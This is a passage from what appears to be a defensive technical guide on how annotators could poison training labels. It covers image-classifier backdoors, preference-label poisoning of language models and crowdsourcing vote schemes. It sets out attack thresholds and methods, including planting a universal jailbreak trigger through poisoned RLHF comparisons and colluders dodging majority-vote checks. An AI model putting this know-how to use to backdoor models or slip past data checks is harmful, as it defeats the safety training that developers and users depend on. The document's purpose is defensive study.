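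Suppose instead that each picture gets one label, and that one annotator labels a random 4% of the dataset, the average share among the 20 most productive crowdworkers in Anthropic's early data. The annotator would label 2,000 pictures, including about 200 of the 5,000 trucks. If FLIP had picked the best 500 flips in the whole dataset, only about 20 would be in this annotator's share. Jha and colleagues tested as few as 100 flips, which gave an attack success rate of 5.5% in their standard setup.

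The annotator could mislabel all 200 trucks, but these would be a random 4% of the trucks in the dataset, and even 500 random flips gave only 7.7%. The attack would also be easy to detect. The annotator's overall accuracy could still be close to 90%, but anyone who checked the truck labels would see that every one was wrong.

A third option is to run FLIP on the 2,000 pictures alone. Jha and colleagues did not test such a small share, but they tested attackers who had only a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training pictures. If each annotator labels 4%, those shares correspond to 5, 10, 15 and 20 colluding annotators out of 25.

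| Who controls the labels | Share of the pictures | Attack success, 500 flips | Attack success, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 4% | not tested | not tested |
| 5 colluding annotators | 20% | 10.9% | 21.8% |
| 10 colluding annotators | 40% | 45.2% | 74.1% |
| 15 colluding annotators | 60% | 68.4% | 92.4% |
| 20 colluding annotators | 80% | 80.0% | 98.5% |
| Someone who can change any label | 100% | 87.2% | 99.8% |

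With a 20% share, FLIP lost nearly all its advantage over random flips, reaching 10.9% and 21.8% where random flips reached 7.7% and 23.0%. Each of the five annotators would have had to make 100 false labels (5% of their work) for the first result and 300 (15%) for the second. Ten annotators would need only 50 false labels each to reach 45.2%. That is 2.5% of their work, roughly the error rate of a good annotator, but it requires 40% of the workforce to collude.

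The full FLIP results therefore apply to someone who can change labels anywhere in the dataset, such as a vendor's employee with access to the delivered file or a reviewer who handles every batch, but not to an ordinary crowdworker who labels a random share of it. One person who rents ten accounts falls in between, depending on how much work those accounts get. This assumes one label per picture, and votes by several annotators would make the attack harder still for a single attacker.

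Two situations remain untested. In the first, the pictures come from a public collection, so an annotator who labels only 4% of them could study all of them in advance and choose flips that fit the rest of the dataset. This would work better than choosing flips without seeing the other pictures, but no one has measured how much better. In the second, the annotator's share isn't random. If a vendor's software sorts the pictures first and sends all the likely trucks to one person, that person labels about 10% of the dataset but could make most of the flips that FLIP selects.

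A newer attack needs a much smaller share of false labels. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who could see only 10% of the training pictures and mislabelled a fraction of those. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.15 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it succeeded 68.2% of the time. FLIP's success rates in the same tests were 20.4% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on CIFAR-100.

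This attacker uses a neural network to find a trigger in the pictures instead of starting with a fixed one. The network searches for a feature that varies among the pictures, has little to do with their classes and is easy for a model to learn, such as a certain background colour. When the attacker could choose from all of CIFAR-10, false labels on 50 pictures, or 0.1% of the total, were enough for a 98.5% success rate. An annotator with a 4% share of the pictures could easily hide 50 false labels, but no one has shown that the best 50 from such a small share would work.

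These comparisons probably understate somewhat how well FLIP works, because Xu and colleagues wanted triggered pictures from every class to be classified as the target, which is more difficult for FLIP than attacking trucks alone. They also call FLIP highly sensitive to the requester's choice of model, whereas Jha and colleagues found that it still worked fairly well when the attacker guessed the model wrong. Both groups found FLIP weak when the attacker sees only a small part of the data.

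The newer method also requires steps that many annotators could not carry out. The attacker has to copy the pictures, train a network on them and choose labels according to its scores. Later, they must pass each picture through that network to add the trigger before giving it to the requester's model. An attacker can do this with an online service that accepts uploaded pictures, but not with a camera on a car.

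### Triggers an annotator can see

An annotator can avoid all this computing by choosing something visible in the pictures as the trigger. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated such an attack on multi-label models, which list all the objects in a picture. The attacker is a dishonest labelling company, and the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light. The attacker leaves "traffic light" off the list for every training picture that shows all three. The trained model then tends to overlook a traffic light when a person and a car are also in view, but reports other traffic lights normally. The same method can make a model report a truck that isn't there or call a car a truck.

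Chen and colleagues tested this on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 categories of object. They changed the labels of 1.5% of the training pictures, or roughly 1,200. They then tested the backdoored models on pictures that contained all three trigger objects and in which a model trained on correct labels had found the traffic light. The backdoored models missed the traffic light in 89.1% or 96.1% of these pictures, depending on the type of model. The overall score for recognising objects fell by half a point or less. On two smaller datasets, they used a person and a car as the trigger and changed the labels of 5% of the pictures, and the models missed the car in 85% to 94% of cases.

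In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large photo collections for single objects that could serve as triggers in ordinary classifiers, which give each picture one label. If every picture of a table with a pencil on it is labelled "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger. The researchers looked for objects that often appear beside many others, and found candidates such as jeans, wheels, chairs, doormats and chain-link fences.

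They then trained models on small datasets, mostly with ten classes, in which 20% of the pictures had false labels. On average, the models gave the target label to 68% of test pictures with the trigger object. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger was 72%, compared with 79% for a model without a backdoor. This is much less impressive than FLIP, because the attacker mislabelled a fifth of the dataset and the accuracy loss was large enough for a careful requester to notice. Wenger and colleagues mainly wanted to give other researchers material for studying such backdoors, so they did not look for the smallest number of false labels that would work.

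An annotator who uses a visible trigger needs only a simple rule, such as "a table with a pencil is a chair", and can apply it to each picture as it appears, without copying files or running software. Colluding annotators can follow the same rule without exchanging lists of pictures.

The attacker can also set off the backdoor by placing the object in front of the camera, without editing a picture. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that physical triggers such as sunglasses and stickers can be highly effective, but that results vary with placement, viewing angle and image quality.

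False labels are also easier to pass off as honest mistakes in multi-label work. Repeatedly labelling trucks "deer" is hard to explain as an accident, but a traffic light missing from a list of eight objects looks like an ordinary oversight. Chen and colleagues argue that such labels are hard to tell from common errors.

### What limits a visible trigger

A single annotator's small share of the pictures also limits this attack, but for a different reason. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 trucks have a person standing next to them, and the annotator uses the person as the trigger. The annotator gets a random 4% of the pictures, so they see about ten of these trucks and label them "deer". Other annotators correctly label the remaining 240 as trucks, so a model trained on all 250 will most likely still classify a truck with a person next to it as a truck.

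*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes this as a general constraint on attackers. Correctly labeled pictures that contain the trigger weaken the shortcut, so ideally the attacker should mislabel every picture with the trigger. Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they compared combinations of two to six objects. Larger combinations worked less well, probably because many other pictures contained most of the same objects and had correct labels.

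Correctly labeled pictures that share the trigger feature do not always defeat the attack. In the test by Xu and colleagues with 10% of the pictures, the other 90% presumably included many such pictures, yet the attack still succeeded. However, their program had searched for an especially learnable feature and could add it to any picture at test time. The attack did much worse when they replaced this search with a choice a person could make by eye, mislabeling the darkest pictures in CIFAR-10. It then succeeded 42.9% of the time with 500 false labels, 11.4% with 250 and 2.9% with 50. Darkness is a vague feature, and a distinctive object might work better, but the result gives reason to doubt that every visible feature will work.

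A trigger made of everyday objects can also expose the attack. People, cars and pencils appear in the requester's test pictures, unlike FLIP's stripes, so the backdoor will cause errors on those pictures if the test labels are correct. When Xu and colleagues repeated the attack by Chen and colleagues on one of the smaller datasets, the model's average score across all classes was 91.8 out of 100, but its score for the class under attack was 74.8. Xu and colleagues' own attack left that class at 93.5. A requester who looks only at the overall score could easily miss such a drop, so it is worth comparing scores for each class and, where possible, for common combinations of objects.

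The attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a rarer trigger. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as hands and faces because they might appear in pictures by accident and set off the backdoor. But a rarer trigger also appears in fewer training pictures, which leaves the attacker fewer labels to falsify. If the trigger is too rare, the model may memorise those few pictures instead of learning a general rule.

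An annotator who is the only person labeling a particular kind of picture escapes most of these limits. A specialist who labels all 400 pictures of a rare road sign could mislabel every sign with a sticker on it, and no other annotator's labels would contradict the false ones. If 40 of the signs had stickers, the false labels would make up 0.04% of a dataset of 100,000 pictures. If the requester's test set contained only a few of these signs, the test would probably miss the problem. None of these experiments shows whether 40 examples of a sticker would be enough to plant a backdoor. Until someone tests this, a requester should treat a rare class with a single annotator as a more likely place for a backdoor than a common class labeled by many people.

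## Estimate what an annotator can plant in a language model through preference labels

A wrong preference label is harder to spot than a wrong label on a picture of a truck, because it records only which of two answers an annotator judged better. Companies use preference labels to make language models more helpful and to teach them to refuse harmful requests. An annotator who controls enough of these labels may be able to plant a trigger that switches those refusals off. The number needed depends largely on whether the annotator only chooses between two given answers or also writes the prompt that the model answers.

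### How comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. First, the requester trains a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting how much annotators would like them. Then the language model writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, the reference model. Annotators do not judge any answers in the second stage.

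The reward model learns through the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A leads by 2 points. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same formula but takes the scores from the language model itself:

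score of an answer = β × ln(its probability under the model in training / its probability under the reference model)

The setting β controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. A then scores 0.07 and B scores −0.07, which implies a 53% chance that the annotator chose A. If the annotator did choose A, training raises the probability of A relative to B a little further.

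### What one false comparison does

Suppose a reward model scores a safe answer 2 points above a harmful one, which corresponds to an 88% predicted chance that an annotator will choose the safe answer. If the annotator does choose it, training raises the safe answer's score relative to the harmful one's with a strength of 0.12, the remaining 12%. If the annotator chooses the harmful answer, training lowers the safe answer's relative score with a strength of 0.88. Flipping the label therefore changes the push by 1.00. If the scores were equal, training would favor whichever answer the annotator chose with a strength of 0.50, so a flip would also change the push by 1.00.

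In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved a matching result for DPO in a log-linear model, a simplified stand-in for a language model in which the numbers describing each answer stay fixed during training. The effect of a flip depends on β and on how much the two answers differ, but not on what the model has learned so far. An attacker or defender who can see the comparisons can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training starts.

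The effect of false comparisons also depends on how many honest ones cover the same kind of choice. Suppose annotators face such a choice 100 times and prefer the safe answer 88 times. The best-fitting gap between the scores of the safe and harmful answers is ln(88/12), or 2.0 points. Flipping one of the 88 preferences reduces the gap to 1.9, and flipping 38 brings it to zero. If the choice comes up only ten times and annotators prefer the safe answer nine times, the gap is 2.2 points. One flip then reduces it to 1.4, and five flips turn it in favour of the harmful answer. An attacker would therefore want a trigger that honest annotators rarely see. Real models generalise from one prompt to another, so the actual numbers will differ.

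### When the annotator also writes the prompt

An annotator who writes prompts can include a trigger that appears in nobody else's work, while one who labels pictures usually cannot add a trigger to them. In the data that Anthropic released in 2022, the same person wrote each prompt and chose between the two answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point this out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* and use the data to test whether such a person could plant a "universal jailbreak", a secret word that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request.

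Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker. They took about 42,500 comparisons in which annotators had judged which answer was less harmful, added the secret word to some of the prompts, and swapped the labels on those prompts so that the more harmful answer won. They then trained reward models and language models based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the higher score to the answer the original annotator preferred.

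| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | about 1,275 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,125 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 212 poisoned comparisons, the reward model scored the wrong answer higher in more than half of the triggered pairs. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall, so a requester's normal tests would not have detected the backdoor. Results were similar for the larger model and for six other triggers.

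The backdoor was much harder to get into the finished language model. It appeared when the researchers poisoned 5% of the comparisons and became stronger at 10%. At 3% it appeared only when they ran the reinforcement learning stage twice over the prompts or poisoned only conversations about murder. The first gave a weaker backdoor than 5% poisoning did, and the second gave one that spread little to other harmful topics. At 5% and above, the trigger also worked on topics missing from the training data, while answers to ordinary prompts stayed as safe as before.

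The attacker loses much of their influence after the first stage. In the second, the language model generates its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can't supply or label harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels because it has to work with honest annotators who often disagree. DPO has no such second stage, so the 5% figure may not apply to it.

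An annotator who again has a 4% share of the work would label about 1,700 of these comparisons. Corrupting the reward model would take 212 poisoned comparisons, or one in eight of that annotator's total. Planting the backdoor in the language model would take about 2,125, more than the annotator's entire output. Two such annotators would have to poison over 60% of their work, and ten would have to poison one comparison in eight. Since work is rarely spread evenly, a single very busy annotator could also label more than 5% of the comparisons, enough to plant the backdoor alone.

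The experiment assumed that the requester uses the same prompts in both stages and does not check the labels, but a requester can change both. Using new prompts in the second stage would keep the trigger out of that stage, which should make the attack harder. Rando and Tramèr also mention having one annotator write the prompt and another choose the answer. The writer could then insert a trigger but would need an accomplice to reward the harmful answer. Searching for harmful prompts would not help, because requesters collect them on purpose to teach the model to refuse. Counting unusual words might help, because all the triggers in the experiment were odd strings that would have stood out after appearing in hundreds of prompts.

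### When the annotator only chooses

Many annotators receive a prompt and two answers that are already written. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, call an attacker who can change only the preference label arguably the most realistic kind. Such an attacker has to work with the words and answers already in the comparisons.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this attack. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B to give harmless answers, but flipped 5% of the labels to make its answers longer, which would cost more for users who pay by length. The flips strongly favoured longer answers but avoided pairs in which one answer was much safer than the other. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 73% of answers became longer. When the researchers instead flipped random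 pairs whose shorter answer had won, only 57% became longer. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with the carefully chosen flips and to 13.7% with the random ones.

In another test, the attacker favoured answers with exclamation marks, and their frequency in the model's answers rose from under 2% to 76%. A requester would notice this change immediately. Neither attack was a backdoor, because both changed the model's behaviour in general.

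Wang and colleagues then tried to add a trigger, the word "How" at the start of a question. It was already common in the prompts, and they flipped labels only on comparisons that contained it. Answers became longer for 70% of the test prompts with the trigger and 54% of those without it. The average length rose by 16 tokens with the trigger and 9 without. The backdoor was weak because "How" mostly amplified a change that also affected other questions. The attack also lowered the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer to "How" questions from 71% to 60%, but a requester would have to test those questions separately to see the drop.

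To get even this result, Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to the whole dataset, which they describe as the worst case. When the attacker could flip only 1% of the labels, choosing them carefully had no clear advantage over choosing them at random.

### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

Kusaka and colleagues studied how few flips an attacker could use to get the same result. The effects of flips add up, so one flip with a large effect can replace two smaller ones that push in the same direction. In a large dataset, many combinations of flips lead to nearly the same reward model, and their method searches for the one with the fewest flips. The method works best when the dataset has far more comparisons than the reward model has features, the numbers it uses to describe an answer.

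They started with the attack by Wang and colleagues, which flips 5% of the labels, and used DPO to train three models with up to 13 billion parameters. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, the method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips. On one of 160,800 comparisons, it needed 20% to 30% fewer, but the attack also became weaker. For example, the smallest model's answers became 27% longer instead of 55% longer. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features, the method didn't reduce the number of flips.

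In the case that required the fewest flipped labels, the attacker had to flip about 3.5% of them, or 5,600 comparisons. An annotator with a 4% share would label about 6,400, so they would have to answer nearly nine in ten falsely, and all the comparisons the attack needed to flip would have to be in their share. Kusaka and colleagues did not test a backdoor trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested attacks with much smaller numbers of flipped labels, 7 among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401, using a log-linear model and public data on people's preferences between answers. They first picked the flips at random, then defined the attacker's target as the model those flips produced. In the 50-comparison test, both of their search methods found exactly those flips, and the retrained model ended up about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. The tests show that an attacker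 can find a small set of flips if one exists, but not that ten flips could make a chatbot ignore its safety training.

The same paper gives requesters a way to rule out some attacks. The number of flips an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. If no single flip has a large effect and the flips push in many different directions, Yang and colleagues can prove for some targets that no attack with a given number of flips or fewer will work. These guarantees apply to the simplified model, and failing to get one doesn't mean an attack exists.

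### Does a larger dataset help?

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with more freedom, who adds whole comparisons, can find answers with almost any desired combination of features, and knows everything about the training. The paper derives limits on how many comparisons this attacker must add to force a chosen overall behaviour on the model. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, so an attack that needs 1,000 false comparisons against 20,000 honest ones would need about 10,000 against 200,000.

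This is good news for a requester worried about general sabotage, because one contractor who picks the worst answers on purpose, as one of Cox's interviewees admitted doing, has less influence as the number of honest labels grows. It is less reassuring about backdoors, because the proof concerns an attacker who wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole and has to overcome the honest data. Honest data that never contain the trigger may do little to prevent a change that appears only with it. Rando and Tramèr found that the share of poisoned data mattered more than how often the model saw it, but they did not test whether a fixed number of poisoned prompts keeps working as the dataset grows.

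Nika and colleagues also compared DPO with RLHF. Their results suggest that when the attacker's target is far from the reference model, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RLHF does.

| Work | What the attacker controls | False comparisons | Effect | Triggered backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and choices | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the language model | Complies with harmful requests | Yes |
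| Wang and colleagues | Choices | 5% | Longer answers | Weak, also affects other prompts |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Choices | About 3.5% to 4.6% | Longer answers | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Choices | 7 of 50, 10 of 401 | Moves a simplified model to a preset target | Not tested |
| Nika and colleagues | Whole added comparisons | Grows with the dataset | Moves the model to a preset target | Not studied |

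None of these experiments produced a sharp backdoor through choices alone, and none limited the attacker to one annotator's share of the comparisons. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the results also may not hold for the much larger models that companies now sell.

### Training methods that tolerate false labels

A requester can also try to make training less sensitive to false labels. Wang and colleagues tried a simple filter that removes the 5% of comparisons that fit the trained model worst. It reduced the share of answers that became longer from 73% to 65% but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. A comparison can fit badly because its label is false or because it contains something unusual and important for the model to learn.

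A second approach estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) bases this estimate on the length of the answers, how predictable they are to the model and how clearly the model favors one. The method gives doubtful labels less weight and can reverse a label that is more likely wrong than right. The paper cites earlier work in which flipping 10% more labels reduced a model's win rate against other answers by 30%, so the method may be worth using for ordinary noise alone. But it looks for the circumstances in which people tend to make mistakes. An attacker who flips labels only when a certain word appears could choose comparisons of ordinary length and difficulty, and the method would have no obvious basis for giving those labels less weight.

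Yang, Xu and Lai, who developed the log-linear attack, also designed a defence against deliberate flips (*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, October 2026). It ranks the comparisons by how much a flip could change the training. The rank is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label, so the requester does not need to know which labels are false. One version removes the highest-ranking comparisons, and a softer version gives them less weight.

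They tested it on 160,000 training comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, again using a log-linear model. They measured how far the model's preferences among possible answers differed from those of a model trained on honest labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest effects, removing them reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less when the attacker chose flips to reach a particular target. Holding the model closer to its starting point gave a distance of 0.130, and also removing the high-ranking comparisons reduced that to 0.118.

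Few requesters will face 30% false labels, which the researchers call a severe stress test. In smaller attacks, losing good comparisons and pulling the model towards its starting point could do more harm than the attack. The requester also has to guess the maximum number of false labels. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence removes or weakens more good data. An annotator who labels 4% of the comparisons and poisons one in eight of them corrupts only 0.5% of the dataset, far below the 20% to 30% at which the defence, with that added pull, consistently beat ordinary DPO.

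### Honest disagreement gives an attacker cover

Redundancy, gold questions and agreement checks all depend on having some idea of the right answer, and preference data often provide only a weak one. In Anthropic's 2022 data, the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A single annotator judged each comparison, so there was no second label to compare with a false one.

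Experts disagree too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), at least three experts, each with a master's degree or higher, compared pairs of long research reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all agreed on 57.8% of the 5,651 pairs. The researchers deliberately chose reports of similar quality because easy comparisons teach a model less, but this also makes a deliberately false label harder to recognise.

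People do not reliably repeat their own preference judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

Agreement is higher in some projects. It was about 80% in a blind second check of 5% of the comparisons in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge legal answers. Human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged answers against written criteria. Their agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.70, but the project discarded 15% of its samples because they could not agree.

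A rough calculation shows how ordinary disagreement over preferences can hide an attacker. Suppose an honest annotator agrees with a reviewer 70% of the time, and an attacker reverses 212 of 1,700 comparisons. The attacker agrees with the reviewer on 70% of the comparisons labeled honestly and 30% of the reversed ones, or 65% overall. If the reviewer rechecks 100 comparisons at random, an honest annotator would still agree on 65 or fewer about one time in six. An annotator who normally labels pictures with 98% accuracy and falsifies the same share of labels would get about 86 of 100 right, which would be hard to miss.

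The calculation treats all comparisons as equally difficult. A reviewer would be more likely to notice a label that ranks detailed help with a crime above a polite refusal. But Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning the most harmful conversations worked about as well as poisoning random ones, so a requester can't assume the false labels will be the most obvious ones.

Clear criteria can make it harder to pass off a false label as honest disagreement. Annotators are less likely to disagree honestly on "Which answer gives dangerous instructions?" than on "Which answer do you prefer?", so a wrong choice stands out more. Asking how strongly the annotator prefers an answer also helps, because a reviewer can start with the strong preferences that look wrong. An attacker could avoid that check by marking every false choice as slight, but training only on strong preferences would exclude those choices.

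Language models can cheaply label every comparison a second time. In *TaP*, their labels matched one another more than 90% of the time and matched human annotators' labels in up to 90% of cases. A requester could use them to find annotators who depart from the usual judgement mainly on prompts with a particular word or topic. Such a pattern would not prove intent, and the models may share the same mistakes, but human reviewers would have a much smaller set of comparisons to examine than in a random check.

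## Choose how many annotators label each item

The estimates so far mostly assumed that one annotator labels each item. If several annotators label it, a false label has to win a vote before it reaches the training set. The usual rule is majority voting, in which the label that most annotators chose becomes the final one. Klie and colleagues describe common variations. If no label has a majority, the requester can discard the item or ask someone else, often an expert, to break the tie. Some requesters accept an item only if all the annotators, or all but one, agree.

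### How often a group wins the vote

With three annotators per truck, a lone attacker has one vote and loses whenever the other two recognise the truck. To win reliably, the attacker needs an accomplice on the same item. Suppose a colluding group makes up a fraction f of the annotators, and the platform picks three annotators at random for each item. The chance that two particular votes belong to the group and the third does not is f²(1 − f), and there are three ways to choose the two. The chance that the group has all three votes is f³. The group therefore holds a majority with probability

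3f²(1 − f) + f³ = 3f² − 2f³

The table applies this to 5,000 trucks. The last column gives the equivalent chance with five votes, where the group needs at least three.

| Group's share of annotators | Majority of three votes | Trucks it controls | Trucks where it has one vote | Majority of five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 36 | 677 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 140 | 1,215 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 520 | 1,920 | 5.8% |

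If a group with a 10% share votes "deer" on every truck it sees, it mislabels about 140 trucks and is outvoted on about 1,215, or roughly nine for each truck it mislabels. With one label per truck it would have mislabelled 500, so voting blocks nearly three quarters of the false labels.

Voting also exposes the group, but only if the requester keeps every vote. Honest annotators who mistake one truck in 500 for a deer would cast about 27 "deer" votes on these trucks, while the group would cast about 1,500. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing individual scores, and reports that the chatbot dataset HelpSteer2 at first contained only the average of its annotators' scores and that its makers added the individual ones later.

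If the group's members know which items they share, they can avoid most of this exposure by voting "deer" only on the 140 trucks where they hold a majority and labeling the other 1,215 correctly. They still get just as many trucks mislabeled, and they are never outvoted. On 135 of the 140, one honest annotator disagrees, and a requester who treats the majority as the truth will record that disagreement as the honest annotator's mistake. One person who runs several rented accounts already knows which items the accounts share.

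The 140 trucks are a random selection, and random false labels worked poorly for planting a backdoor in the tests by Jha and colleagues. With voting, a group needs 12% of the annotators to control 4% of the pictures, a share that one busy annotator might control with single labels. Voting protects much less against very large groups, which need 43% of the annotators to control 40% of the pictures, barely more than they would need without voting.

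### What the formula assumes

The formula treats each vote as a separate random draw from a large pool. In a small pool, colluders are less likely to cast two of the votes on an item, because one person cannot vote on it twice. Two colluders among 20 annotators control 1.6% of the items instead of the formula's 2.8%, and one attacker among ten controls none. However, platforms usually enforce this rule by account, and one person can hold several accounts. For example, Amazon's Ground Truth requires three different workers when a requester orders three labels, according to AWS's *Enhanced data labeling*, but one person could hold all three accounts.

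The formula also assumes that honest annotators are always right. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, used a dataset in which annotators decided whether two product listings described the same item. Honest annotators were right about 79% of the time. If their errors are independent, two honest annotators are both right 62% of the time, and a lone attacker would win the remaining 38% of votes among three annotators. On photographs of trucks, the attacker would win less than 1%, because an honest annotator would have to mistake the same truck for a deer.

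Honest errors often aren't independent, because annotators struggle with the same blurred pictures, follow the same faulty instructions or consult the same chatbot. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studied a severe case in which honest experts' errors can be linked in any way, and the adversaries know the truth, see everyone's answers and collude. It proved that the gap in loss between the best voting rule and an ideal one depends on the adversaries' share of the votes, not the number of votes. In that worst case, buying more votes helps only if it reduces the adversaries' share.

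Tahmasebian and colleagues also simulated attackers who answered truthfully except on chosen items. They used the product dataset, which has three answers per item, and 1,000 tweets with 20 answers each. As they added attackers, overall accuracy rose because the attackers answered the other items truthfully, but accuracy on the chosen items fell. With three answers per item, the attack succeeded even when it covered a large share of the items. The two datasets differ in more than the number of answers per item, but in a separate test on artificial data with 20% attackers, accuracy also rose with the number of answers.

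In these simulations, attackers who wanted to cause general damage needed a much smaller share of the workforce to drive accuracy to zero if they knew every other answer and the aggregation rule. Tahmasebian and colleagues doubt that real attackers would know so much. An outsider probably would not, but a vendor's employee with access to the answers might.

### What each extra label buys

The next table compares five ways to label the same 5,000 trucks. The group again makes up 10% of the annotators and votes "deer" on every truck, and honest annotators make no mistakes. In the second row, an honest reviewer settles any disagreement.

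| Scheme | Labels bought | Trucks mislabelled | Trucks with conflicting votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 5,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Second label on a random 10% | 5,500 | 455 | 90 |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 10,900 | 140 | 900 |
| Three labels | 15,000 | 140 | 1,350 |
| Five labels | 25,000 | 43 | 2,048 |

Getting a second label on a sample of the items costs little and exposes attackers, but it blocks very few false labels. The labelling platform Labelbox has offered this as its default, with two labels on 10% of the items. If a lone attacker labels 50 trucks "deer", about five of them get a second label, and the chance that none does is 0.5%. The other 45 false labels go into the training set unless someone follows up on the disagreements. Even the five may survive, because Labelbox treats the first set of annotations as final until a reviewer chooses another, and an attacker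 who works quickly would often be first.

Buying a third label only when the first two disagree blocks as many false labels as buying three from the start, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. It costs 27% less in this example and would save more on a dataset with fewer attacked items. But no one disagrees with the false label when the first two annotators both belong to the group, which happens on about 50 trucks. With three labels from the start, the group casts all three votes on only about five.

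A high maximum number of labels can give less protection than it appears to, because collection may stop early. The annotation company Appen recommends at least two judgments per item and a maximum of three to five. One of its stopping rules ends collection when enough judgments match, and by default the number of matching judgments required is the minimum the requester ordered. If that minimum is two and every annotator chooses either "truck" or "deer", two of the first three answers must match, so collection stops by the third answer. A requester who wants the protection of five votes has to require three matching answers.

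Requiring unanimity makes it harder to insert a false label but much easier to remove a true one. In the example with three labels, the group could get a false label accepted on only five trucks, but it could force the requester to discard about 1,350, because a single "deer" vote is enough. Removal can help an attacker who uses a visible trigger, since correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger weaken the backdoor. A requester should therefore have new annotators relabel disputed items, or at least check whether the discarded ones have something in common.

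A requester with a fixed budget will also feel pressure to buy fewer labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets about emotion to measure how well a few votes on an item predict what other annotators will say. One additional vote improved the predictions, but the next added only about a third as much. In all 15 comparisons simulated with a fixed number of votes, spreading the votes over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer. The researchers claim this only for their datasets, and they did not simulate attackers. A requester worried about a backdoor could buy single labels for most items and extra labels for the classes where a false label would do the most harm.

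### Who chooses which items an annotator gets

All these figures depend on random assignment. If annotators can choose their tasks, a group can concentrate its votes on the same trucks. With three labels per truck, a group that makes up 10% of the annotators has about 1,500 of the 15,000 votes. If its members work in pairs, they control 750 trucks instead of 140. If they work in threes, they control 500, and no check based on disagreement would flag those trucks because none of them has an honest vote.

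Some systems let annotators influence which items they get, even if they can't choose items directly. In *Ensuring Equal Distribution of Tasks Among Workers in AWS Ground Truth*, a post on AWS's help forum, a customer complained that tasks went to whoever took them first. With one label per image, a single worker could complete the whole job. When a job needs several labels per image, colluding annotators who log in as soon as it opens may get many of the same images.

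Assigning tasks in batches creates a similar risk. Platforms often do this because it is cheaper and more convenient, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021). If the same three people label a batch of 50 trucks, two colluders among them control all 50. On average, batching does not change how many trucks the colluding group controls, but it makes coordination easier because members need to recognise only one shared batch instead of 50 separate pictures.

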